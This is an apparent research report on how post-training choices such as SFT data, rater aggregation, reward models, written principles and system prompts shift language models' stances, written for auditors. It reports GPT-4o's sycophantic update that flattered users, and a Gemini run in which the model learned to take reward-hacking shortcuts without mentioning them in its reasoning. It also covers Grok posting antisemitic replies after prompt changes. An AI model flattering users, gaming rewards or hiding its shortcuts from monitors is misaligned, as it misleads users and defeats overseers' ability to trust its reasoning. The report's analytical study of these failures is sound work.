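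The average amount of yielding was usually present before post-training, which raised or lowered it by a median of 0.11. In the Olmo 3 family, post-training lowered it for the chat model and raised it for the reasoning model. Which questions a model yielded on depended mostly on post-training. For example, two models that different teams had trained from the same Llama 3.1 base responded very differently when the user disagreed with the verdict on someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The probability of a changed verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, and from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own version.

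Huang and Cai then tested how well other checkpoints could predict a released model's pattern, after accounting for verdicts that changed even without pressure. For Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, using its own checkpoint after DPO as the predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while using another model from the same base removed 19%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved much more of the original pattern. For five versions of Olmo 3 trained this way, the base model alone removed between 33% and 94% of the error. This suggests that SFT and DPO cause most of the change in the pattern, but the data, method and length of training all varied together, so Huang and Cai could not determine which was responsible.

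These results are useful to an auditor with limited time. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Huang and Cai picked the 48 questions, out of 240, on which the released model yielded most. A list of the same length from the model's own DPO checkpoint shared 90% of these questions, while a list from a related model shared 50%. An auditor who tested the related model instead, because its weights were public, would miss half of the questions on which the released model yields most.

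Their work also shows that the boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. In Olmo 3, yielding jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when Ai2 added instruction-style data to the later part of pretraining. Ai2 chose that data, just as it chose the SFT data. An inventory of developer choices that begins at SFT would omit this one, and its effect would look like a natural property of the base model.

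### From small open models to frontier ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 billion to 11 billion parameters, because experimenters need access to weights and must pay for many runs. The effects don't seem to shrink with size within the tested range. WildChat had nearly the same influence on both Llama models, Huang and Cai found the same pattern from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and Dierking and colleagues saw default answers collapse in a commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini. The largest frontier models are well outside the tested range.

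Differences in the recipe are probably a bigger obstacle than differences in size. Bhatia and colleagues trained each model on a single SFT data set for three full passes. A production pipeline may mix dozens of sources, so replacing one would normally change the neutral share by much less than 0.37. A safety data set that makes up less than 1% of the mixture, like the one in Apertus, might still determine how the model handles the few prompts it covers. Production models also go through later rounds of training that may weaken or strengthen the stances from SFT. Huang and Cai found that some models, including Apertus 1.5, acquired most of their final pattern of yielding in the last stage.

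The experiments are therefore good evidence of which kinds of choice can matter, but poor evidence of how much a given choice matters in a frontier model. If the choice of author for the example answers can shift a small model's stance by 0.3, a developer has reason to test that choice in its own pipeline. The developer cannot assume that its own model shifted by the same amount, or that it didn't shift.

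The developer can do part of this test without any new training. Teams normally save a checkpoint after each stage, so the developer can put the same immigration questions to every checkpoint, using computing power only to generate and judge the answers. The scores would show whether the model's stance changed during SFT, preference optimisation or a later round of reinforcement learning. They would not identify which choice within that stage caused the change, but the developer could use them to decide which stage to pay to rerun.

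## Testing the effect of raters, rating scales and reward models

If checkpoint scores suggest that a model's answers changed during preference optimisation, the ratings may be the cause. Developers choose the raters, the rating scale, and how to handle disagreement between raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied these choices one at a time.

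The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five prompts, each with a model's response, and rated every response on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Raters used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. To get a range of views, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, with empathy, or with a focus on equality. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

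The team used these ratings to train seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, mostly with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's new responses from 0 to 1. Two experts checked its scores for 50 responses and agreed with 85% of them. The table gives the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models, averaged over all seven.

| What the researchers did with the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity |
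|---|---|
| Kept all of them, on the five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Averaged them for each response | −0.229 |
| Converted them to a three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Converted them to a binary scale | −0.198 |
| Took a majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| Kept one rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ratings from the same people lowered toxicity by either 0.242 or 0.039, depending on a processing step that takes a few lines of code and that a developer might never mention.

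### More data or less noise

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information, which a majority vote discards. But keeping every rating also yields about three times as many labels as keeping one per response (5,475 toxicity ratings on 1,761 responses).

The supplement doesn't give the number of training examples for each method, but the number of labels is probably not the main cause of the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. Averaging also leaves one label per response, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The gap over majority vote was 0.084 for keeping every rating and 0.071 for averaging. The methods may still have produced different numbers of training pairs, because DPO needs a better-rated and a worse-rated response, and equal labels produce no pair.

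Averaging also removes the disagreement from the data, so preserving disagreement can't be the main cause either. Noise is a more likely explanation. Three raters choosing among five options often produce no majority. If they rate a response 1, 3 and 4, the vote is tied, and the researchers pick one of the three ratings at random. The average, 2.67, rounds to 3 and uses all three ratings. This would explain why a majority vote did little better than keeping one rater's answer. Ali and colleagues report that keeping all ratings was 53% more effective than a vote, but a developer with 100 raters per response would rarely face such ties and might see a much smaller advantage.

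The weak result for unanimous ratings is probably due mostly to the small amount of data. If raters disagreed on 85% of responses, this method kept only about 260 of the 1,761. Training on 260 randomly chosen responses, with their ratings averaged, would show how much of the weak result comes from having less data.

Dataset size also complicates the comparison of scales. All raters used the five-point scale. The researchers made the three-point version by merging strong and mild ratings, then made the binary version by dropping the neutral ones. The second step, which only removed ratings, produced 0.027 of the 0.044 gap between the five-point and binary scales. A real binary scale might give a different result, because raters would have to choose "toxic" or "not toxic" for the items they had rated neutral.

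### Who the raters are

Ali and colleagues also trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini marked emotional awareness as present or absent. On this measure, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'.

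Only the first of these gaps is measured on the same scale as the aggregation results. The gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote was 2.4 times as large as this first gap, and the gap between the five-point and binary scales was 1.3 times as large. In this study, how the ratings were processed mattered more than whether women or men gave them.

The choice of raters may still matter, because the group experiments used less data. The 138 Black participants rated five responses each, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of any one quality, and the researchers used the same number of ratings for both groups in each comparison. With more ratings, the groups' models might have differed more. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

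The study's finding that men rated responses "18% less toxic" refers to odds, so if women had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, men would have a 45% chance. The toxicity scores of the trained models also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges toxicity. If men and women disagree about blunt answers, the way GPT-4o-mini scores such answers determines whose ratings seem to produce the less toxic model. An auditor can use the size of the gap between the scores without accepting that the lower score is better.

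Training only on ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by 0.146, as much as training on a single toxicity rating per response. When the researchers combined both kinds of rating, training with the DPO algorithm lowered toxicity by 0.159, while training with GRPO lowered it by only 0.020. The algorithm may not be the only reason for this gap, because GRPO trains a model on newly written answers, which no participant had rated, and it is unclear how the researchers scored them.

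### When the principles don't settle the case

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much discretion written principles leave to raters and how raters use it. They studied two public sets of human comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public how a model should behave. For every pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or whether neither did.

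| Case | Definition | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other | Nothing, if the rater follows the principles |
| Conflict | At least two principles favour different answers | Which principle wins |
| Indifference | No principle favours either answer | Everything |

Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts. In one of them, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is "the way to go". The first answer suggests thinking about how belief in God can be good for the friend, and the second asks how the user wants to persuade them. A score of +1 means a preference for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for neither. "Balance both sides" and "avoid harm" each get +1, "be helpful" and "be obedient" each get −1, and the other 17 principles get 0. Multiplying the scores for "balance both sides" and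 "be helpful" gives −1, which marks a conflict.

The human rater chose the first answer, which counts as a win for "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" over each of the two principles that favored the second answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose the first answer, DeepSeek-V3 chose the second, and GPT-4o showed no preference. The rater may have chosen the first answer because they cared about balance, were religious, or found the second answer too short.

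Across many conflicts, the wins reveal a rater's priorities. Buyl and colleagues define the supremacy of principle $c$ over principle $c'$ for rater $a$ as

$$\text{PS}_{c>c'}(a) = P\big(\text{Pref}_a \times \text{Pref}_c = 1 \,\big|\, \text{Pref}_c \times \text{Pref}_{c'} = -1,\ \text{Pref}_a \neq 0\big)$$

The researchers measure how often a rater sides with principle $c$ when it conflicts with principle $c'$. They then give each principle a weight $w$, chosen so that $\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$ is as close as possible to these shares. If a rater sides with "balance both sides" over "be helpful" 70% of the time, the weight for "balance both sides" would be about 0.85 higher. Discretion discrepancy is the percentage of principle pairs that two raters rank in opposite order. A separate measure, discretion arbitrariness, is how often a rater goes against a consensus.

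| Rater | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy with people, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model, Llama 3 | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model, Mistral | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 before PPO | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 after PPO | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
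| Mistral before PPO | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after PPO | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o almost never went against a consensus because it was also the judge that decided what the consensus was.

"Arbitrary" is too strong for the 28.9%. One principle is enough to make a consensus if the other 20 are neutral, so a rater could count as arbitrary for preferring an answer that sounded slightly human, against the principle "avoid human-like identity". The HH-RLHF raters also worked before this list existed, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of the principles. It is safer to say that these 21 principles fail to predict more than a quarter of people's choices even where none of them conflict. A published list of principles may therefore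 be a poor guide to what a developer's ratings reward.

The reward models ranked the principles much as people did, but the language models trained with them did not. PPO left both Llama 3 and Mistral about as far from human priorities as before. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that PPO mostly preserves a model's earlier stances. But Buyl and colleagues tested the language models by asking them to choose between two finished answers, while PPO trains a model to write answers, so PPO might have changed what the models wrote without changing how they judged answers.

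*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes a similar point about audits in general, because a test on fixed pairs never samples the model's own answers. Razeghi also wants raters or developers to record why one principle prevailed over another, as a judge does. Nobody could do this for every case, so a sample is more practical. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has 43,835 training pairs, and if 15% to 20% of them are conflicts, raters settled about 6,600 to 8,800 conflicts without recording a reason. If raters named the deciding principle in 400 conflicts between the same two principles, and one won 70% of the time, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Whether a developer should correct the raters' priorities depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have.

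### What a reward model learns besides the ratings

Reward models can also pick up preferences that nobody asked for. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied two versions of a small open reward model, one of them trained on HH-RLHF in addition to the earlier data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the training was meant to reward. The other 17, which Revel and colleagues call "spoiler features", included eloquence and a positive tone. They estimated how much each feature adds to an answer's score:

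$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(y) + \varepsilon$$

$f_k(y)$ is 1 if the answer has feature $k$ and 0 if not, $\alpha_x$ accounts for anything specific to the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the number of points that feature $k$ adds when the other features stay the same.

Harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the version without HH-RLHF to 2.09 in the version with it, as intended. Eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.81 points still give an eloquent answer a 69% chance of beating a plain one that is otherwise the same. If the answer that argues for open borders is better written than the one that lays out both sides, it could win for that reason alone. The preference for eloquence existed before HH-RLHF, so an inventory that lists only the latest set of ratings would miss its source. A reward model's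 entry should also name the data it was trained on earlier.

In 26% of pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected, even after training. In 8% of pairs, its ranking matched theirs before training but not after. These mismatches may not all be reward model errors. Where the reward model's ranking differed from people's both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched theirs only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model's ranking had matched throughout. Some of the human labels may be mistakes, or the two models may apply the same standard of harmlessness, one that the raters didn't hold.

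Revel and colleagues also had another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When the rewording made the preferred answer less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 12% to 13%. This bias is small, but preference optimisation applies it at every step, and a model can raise its score by sounding more cheerful.

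### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

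OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what made a ChatGPT update sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

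An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. The first change adds user feedback, weighted half as much as the main signal. Feedback gives the honest answer 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9, so the honest answer still scores higher, by 1.10 to 1.05. The second change lets the model use its memory of the user, which adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score. With only this change, the honest answer scores higher by 1.0 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher by 1.15 to 1.10.

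OpenAI probably would not have caught this with a bare list of decisions. It added the signal deliberately and could explain it a week later, so someone had probably written it down. The failure was in the testing and the decision to release. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles discouraged sycophancy, but it did not test for it before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

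A fuller log might have helped. If each entry had to name the behaviours a change could foreseeably affect and the test for each one, the entry for the thumbs-up signal should have listed sycophancy and shown that no test covered it. The log would also have needed an entry for the combined model, since the separate entries would all have looked fine. OpenAI might still have gone ahead, given how much weight it put on the positive results. A rule written in advance about what to do when testers' judgements conflict with the metrics would have made going ahead harder.

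### A penalty on the wrong text

The second case comes from a small experimental run at Google, not a released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

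During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

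If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. So most of the 61% drop came from a change in the model's vocabulary rather than from the model openly taking fewer shortcuts.

A decision log would probably not have caught this fault, because nobody had decided to penalise the reasoning. At best, the log would have recorded the intention to apply the penalty only to the solution. Someone would then have had to compare that with an automatic record of the text each grader received. "Unrecorded" isn't quite the right word for the fault either, since the setting may well have been in a file that nobody checked.

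The same mistake could affect training on contested questions. Suppose a developer penalises answers that take a side on immigration, and the grader also reads the model's reasoning. Training might then teach the model to stop mentioning politics in its reasoning while still favouring one side in its answers. The reasoning would mislead an auditor who used it to find out why the model answered as it did.

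### Why political stances can stay put

These effects can be real even though Bhatia and colleagues found that common preference data barely moves a model's political stances. They also found that most pairs of responses in such data hardly differ in stance, which would explain the small shift and also limits the effect of how a developer combines the ratings.

Suppose 69% of raters prefer the neutral answer whenever two answers take different stances on immigration. If only 10 of 100 pairs differ in stance, keeping all ratings gives the neutral side a net advantage of about four pairs, and taking a majority vote raises it to ten. If all 100 pairs differ in stance, the same switch raises the advantage from 38 to 100. How the ratings are combined therefore matters about ten times as much in the second set.

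Ordinary preference data resembles the first set for stances and the second for tone, and sometimes for toxicity. Ali and colleagues widened the differences by having a model answer as a believer in patriarchy and then with a focus on equality. The number of pairs also matters. GPT-4 Turbo found no clear winner on helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of HH-RLHF pairs, but the remaining pairs, about 43,000, were apparently enough to change how the reward model scores harmlessness. Far fewer pairs probably contain opposing views on immigration.

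Measuring average stance can also miss a rise in sycophancy like GPT-4o's, which would show up in the "ask influence" that Pradhan and colleagues measure.

None of these experiments measured political stances after changing only the rating scale or the way of combining ratings. Ali and colleagues have published their data and code, so another team could retrain the seven models under each method and ask them about immigration.

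## Testing the effect of written principles and system prompts

Raters and grading models usually work from a document of written principles, so a developer can change which responses are rated highly by rewriting it. In the simplest arrangement, human raters read the principles as instructions and use discretion in cases the principles don't cover.

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses models for most of this work. TDWI (2026) describes two phases. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, sometimes several times, and the developer uses the final version as an SFT example. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers and another model picks the one that fits the principles better. In the first phase, for example, the model might replace a draft that argues for open borders with a balanced answer, based on a principle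 about respecting the user's autonomy.

Anthropic used a variant of constitutional AI to give Claude traits such as curiosity. In an interview quoted in *Product, UX, and Model Character*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Anthropic's Amanda Askell says she wrote descriptions of the traits. The model then wrote messages that users might send, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they showed the trait. The data included no human ratings, so a few sentences of description replaced the thousands of human comparisons that would otherwise be needed.

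A model can also learn from the document itself. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the relevant principles before it answers. Anthropic includes its constitution in Claude's training data, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### What a published document leaves open

After publishing its principles, a developer still has to decide which passages to use, how often to use them, what to ask the grader, and how to handle conflicts between principles. Suppose a charter has ten principles, and a grader compares two answers to the immigration question. Two principles favour Answer A, which lays out both sides, and one favours Answer B, which argues for open borders. The other seven are irrelevant to the choice.

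One developer shows the grader a single random principle each time and has it choose at random when that principle doesn't favour either answer. Answer A then wins 55% of comparisons. A second developer shows the grader the whole charter and asks which answer fits better overall, and A might win every time. A third adds a line to the grading prompt that puts the principle favouring B first in any conflict, so B wins every time. All three could publish the same charter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first developer's ratings give A a lead of only 0.20 points, while the second developer's keep raising it.

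Apertus's developers put the whole charter in their grading prompt without explaining why. Most companies don't publish even that much. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI deliberately leaves the training recipe out of it because the recipe may change when the intended behaviour does not. That is sensible for a public document, but an auditor then needs a second record. For each stage of training, it should list the version of the document, the passages used, the number of examples made from each, the full grading prompt and the rule for resolving conflicts.

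### Stress-testing a specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that such documents leave unsettled. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier Anthropic study had found in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they had three models write a user request that made it hard to satisfy both values. The models also wrote two variants of the request in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. After removing refusals and unfinished attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, and they concentrated on a varied subset of about 300,000.

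Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then matched every real answer to one of these descriptions. For a request $x$ and a set of models $M$, the disagreement score is

$$D(x,M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

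Here $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$, and SD is the standard deviation. Suppose a request about closing the border sets national sovereignty against compassion. If five models score 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 on sovereignty, the standard deviation is 1.79. If they score 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3 on compassion, it is 0.63. The disagreement score is the larger of the two, 1.79. Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement score of 1.5 or more as high, and at that level at least two models must be three or more points apart.

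On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI models tended to favour efficiency.

The researchers then checked answers from OpenAI's five models against its Model Spec, the only detailed specification public at the time. Three judge models read the Spec and each answer, and an answer failed if a majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table covers 1,000 requests from each group, and its last row is calculated from the two above it.

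| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All five fail, as a share of requests with any failure | 4.6% | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the third row. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, they found a conflict between "assume best intentions" and the safety restrictions. When a user asks for risky information that has legitimate research uses, helping breaks the restrictions, while refusing fails to assume best intentions.

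The last row makes the inference less certain. Failures of every kind become more common as disagreement rises, but the share of failures in which all five models fail hardly changes. That share should fall as answers become more varied, so the fact that it doesn't is some evidence for contradictions in the Spec. But requests that produce more disagreement may also be harder, and five models from one company may have the same training mistakes.

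The judges accepted all five answers on 17.9% of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most (first row). In one example, every model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe. The Spec permitted both kinds of answer, so the difference must come from the training data, the graders, the base model or some other part of the pipeline.

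The judges often disagreed about the rules too. Pairs of judges reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall kappa was 0.42. One request was for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the resulting outline because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. A developer that used one of these models as a grader would also be choosing its reading of "factual", probably without noticing. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of all answers and o3 flagged 36%, so the choice of grader also affects how strict the training is.

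In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that taking the values from Claude's conversations and relying mainly on Claude models to score the answers may have biased the results. They also caution that models differ for reasons other than gaps in a specification. Since they designed the requests to create conflicts, their percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter such conflicts.

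### How three companies describe the use of their documents

Anthropic gives the most specific account of how its principles enter training. *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data: material that helps it understand the document, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. It doesn't give the amounts of data or the grading prompts. The current page for *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and says the company aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Anthropic wrote the text mainly for Claude to read. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so an auditor of a specialised model can't assume that it applies.

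OpenAI writes its *Model Spec* (2025) mainly for people. In a podcast, OpenAI staff said they never change its wording just to teach models better, whereas Anthropic may choose a word for its effect on training. Most of the *Model Spec* still consists of direct instructions to the model, so the two approaches are not completely separate.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. On training, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports only that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI said current models don't yet fully reflect the new version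 and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise it. If an auditor finds a mismatch between a model released that autumn and the October text, the cause may therefore be a delay in adopting the new version rather than a fault.

Microsoft released Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. It is therefore not a sound basis for explaining the answers of existing models.

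None of the three companies gives enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the effect of a single principle. From Anthropic's account, an outsider can at least tell what kinds of records to ask for. If Claude used the constitution to rank answers about immigration, someone wrote the ranking prompt, and Anthropic could in principle repeat the ranking with a different prompt.

### The Grok incidents

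A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, without any training, and the new text applies to every later conversation. Two incidents at xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X, show how quickly this can change what a model says about politics.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to the system prompt early on 14 May. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not identify the employee responsible. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see each change, prevent employees from editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change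 for an incident in February, when Grok briefly ignored certain sources.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler. The prompt repository showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and that it deleted this line after the replies appeared. But in its statement on 12 July, xAI mainly blamed a different change, an update to code outside the language model. The update had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people.

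An outsider with only the repository could have found a real change, made at about the right time, and still missed what xAI considered the root cause. A complete history of the text that reaches a model would have to cover all its possible sources, including the main prompt, tool descriptions, stored memories of the user and code that inserts instructions for a particular product.

The two incidents also call for different remedies. A review that nobody could bypass would have stopped the May change. In July, the company needed to know which instructions its own code was adding, so an automatic log of the full text sent to the model would have helped more than another approval step.

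### Who publishes system prompts

In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major companies that published their prompts, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Later that year, IBM and AI21 Labs also earned the Foundation Model Transparency Index's point for disclosing a default prompt, and Apertus publishes its own. These findings are from particular dates, and a company can stop publishing its prompts.

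Nobody outside a company can confirm that its published prompt history is complete. The date on a file in a public repository shows when the file changed, which may not be when the company changed the live product. Companies also test alternative prompts on some users, and a single public file would not show who received which version.

Outsiders also need disclosure to check whether developers keep their promises. OpenAI commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Without the full prompts, outsiders can look for signs of a breach only in the model's answers. The word "intentionally" makes the commitment even harder to check, because the same instruction can have different motives. A sentence telling the model to avoid political opinions could be there to protect objectivity or to avoid controversy, and outsiders would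 need a recorded reason to tell which.

### How far a prompt can move the answers

Pradhan and colleagues asked six models to argue for a given side of a contested question, and the replies moved across nearly the whole scale. Because the instruction came from the user and explicitly asked for one side, the result is closer to an upper limit than to the effect of an ordinary system prompt. A line such as "be sceptical of mainstream sources" would probably shift replies less, and the direction of the shift is harder to predict.

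Directly testing a system prompt would take far fewer resources than any other experiment on post-training. The developer asks the same model the same immigration questions under the old prompt and the new one, then compares the stance scores. Because the model doesn't change, seed noise from training doesn't affect the comparison, but chance in the choice of questions and the wording of the answers still does.

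Suppose the change in support varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 50 questions, the standard error of the average change is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.042$$

and a change has to exceed about 0.083 to pass the conventional threshold for statistical significance. With 500 questions, 0.026 is enough. At five answers per question, the larger test requires 5,000 answers across the two prompts, which a company could generate and grade before each change goes live. Had xAI run even the smaller test with ordinary, unrelated questions added, it might well have caught the May change, although a test protects nobody if an employee can skip it.

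The result would apply only to the model tested. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can leave a model unable to take the opposite side when instructed to, so the same prompt may balance one model's answers but barely change another's. A developer that retrains its model should therefore repeat the test, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Detailed rules and broad principles

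Companies disagree about how much written principles should settle in advance. OpenAI argues for explicit rules because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make on contested questions, and because people couldn't debate what a model should refuse if the only rule were "be helpful and safe". A written rule also lets users tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended.

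Rules are also easier to test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, by OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026), describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

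These numbers are useful mainly for spotting large differences. The model that did the grading also got the top score, and with 596 prompts a gap of two points could easily be chance. There are fewer than three prompts per clause, so the test can't show whether a model reliably follows any one rule. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt set is small for a document as broad as the Spec and consists of simple, everyday requests. They also gave the grader a short note on what compliance means for each prompt. They explain that the Spec should be enough in theory, but the notes made grading more accurate. Even a detailed rule therefore needed further interpretation to be checked accurately, and the notes should be part of the record.

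An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour, and that good judgment in new situations requires applying broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules. This is a good argument, because nobody can write a rule for every question about immigration, and a model that has learned only the listed cases may behave strangely in others.

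OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution differ in how much they rely on rules. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules can't capture everything, and its October revision puts more weight on judgment. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the Spec still consists of rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the contrast may even have grown.

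Broad principles make the rest of the pipeline more important to an auditor. If a constitution includes fairness as a principle but doesn't define it for political questions, the example answers, the grading prompt and the grader's own habits define it instead. Anthropic may have excellent reasons for each of these choices, but the constitution can't substitute for them. With a detailed rule, such as a requirement to present both sides of a policy debate, an auditor can at least check the model's answers without seeing any of the training. The stress test suggests this advantage is smaller than it appears on hard cases, where capable judges interpret the same rules differently.

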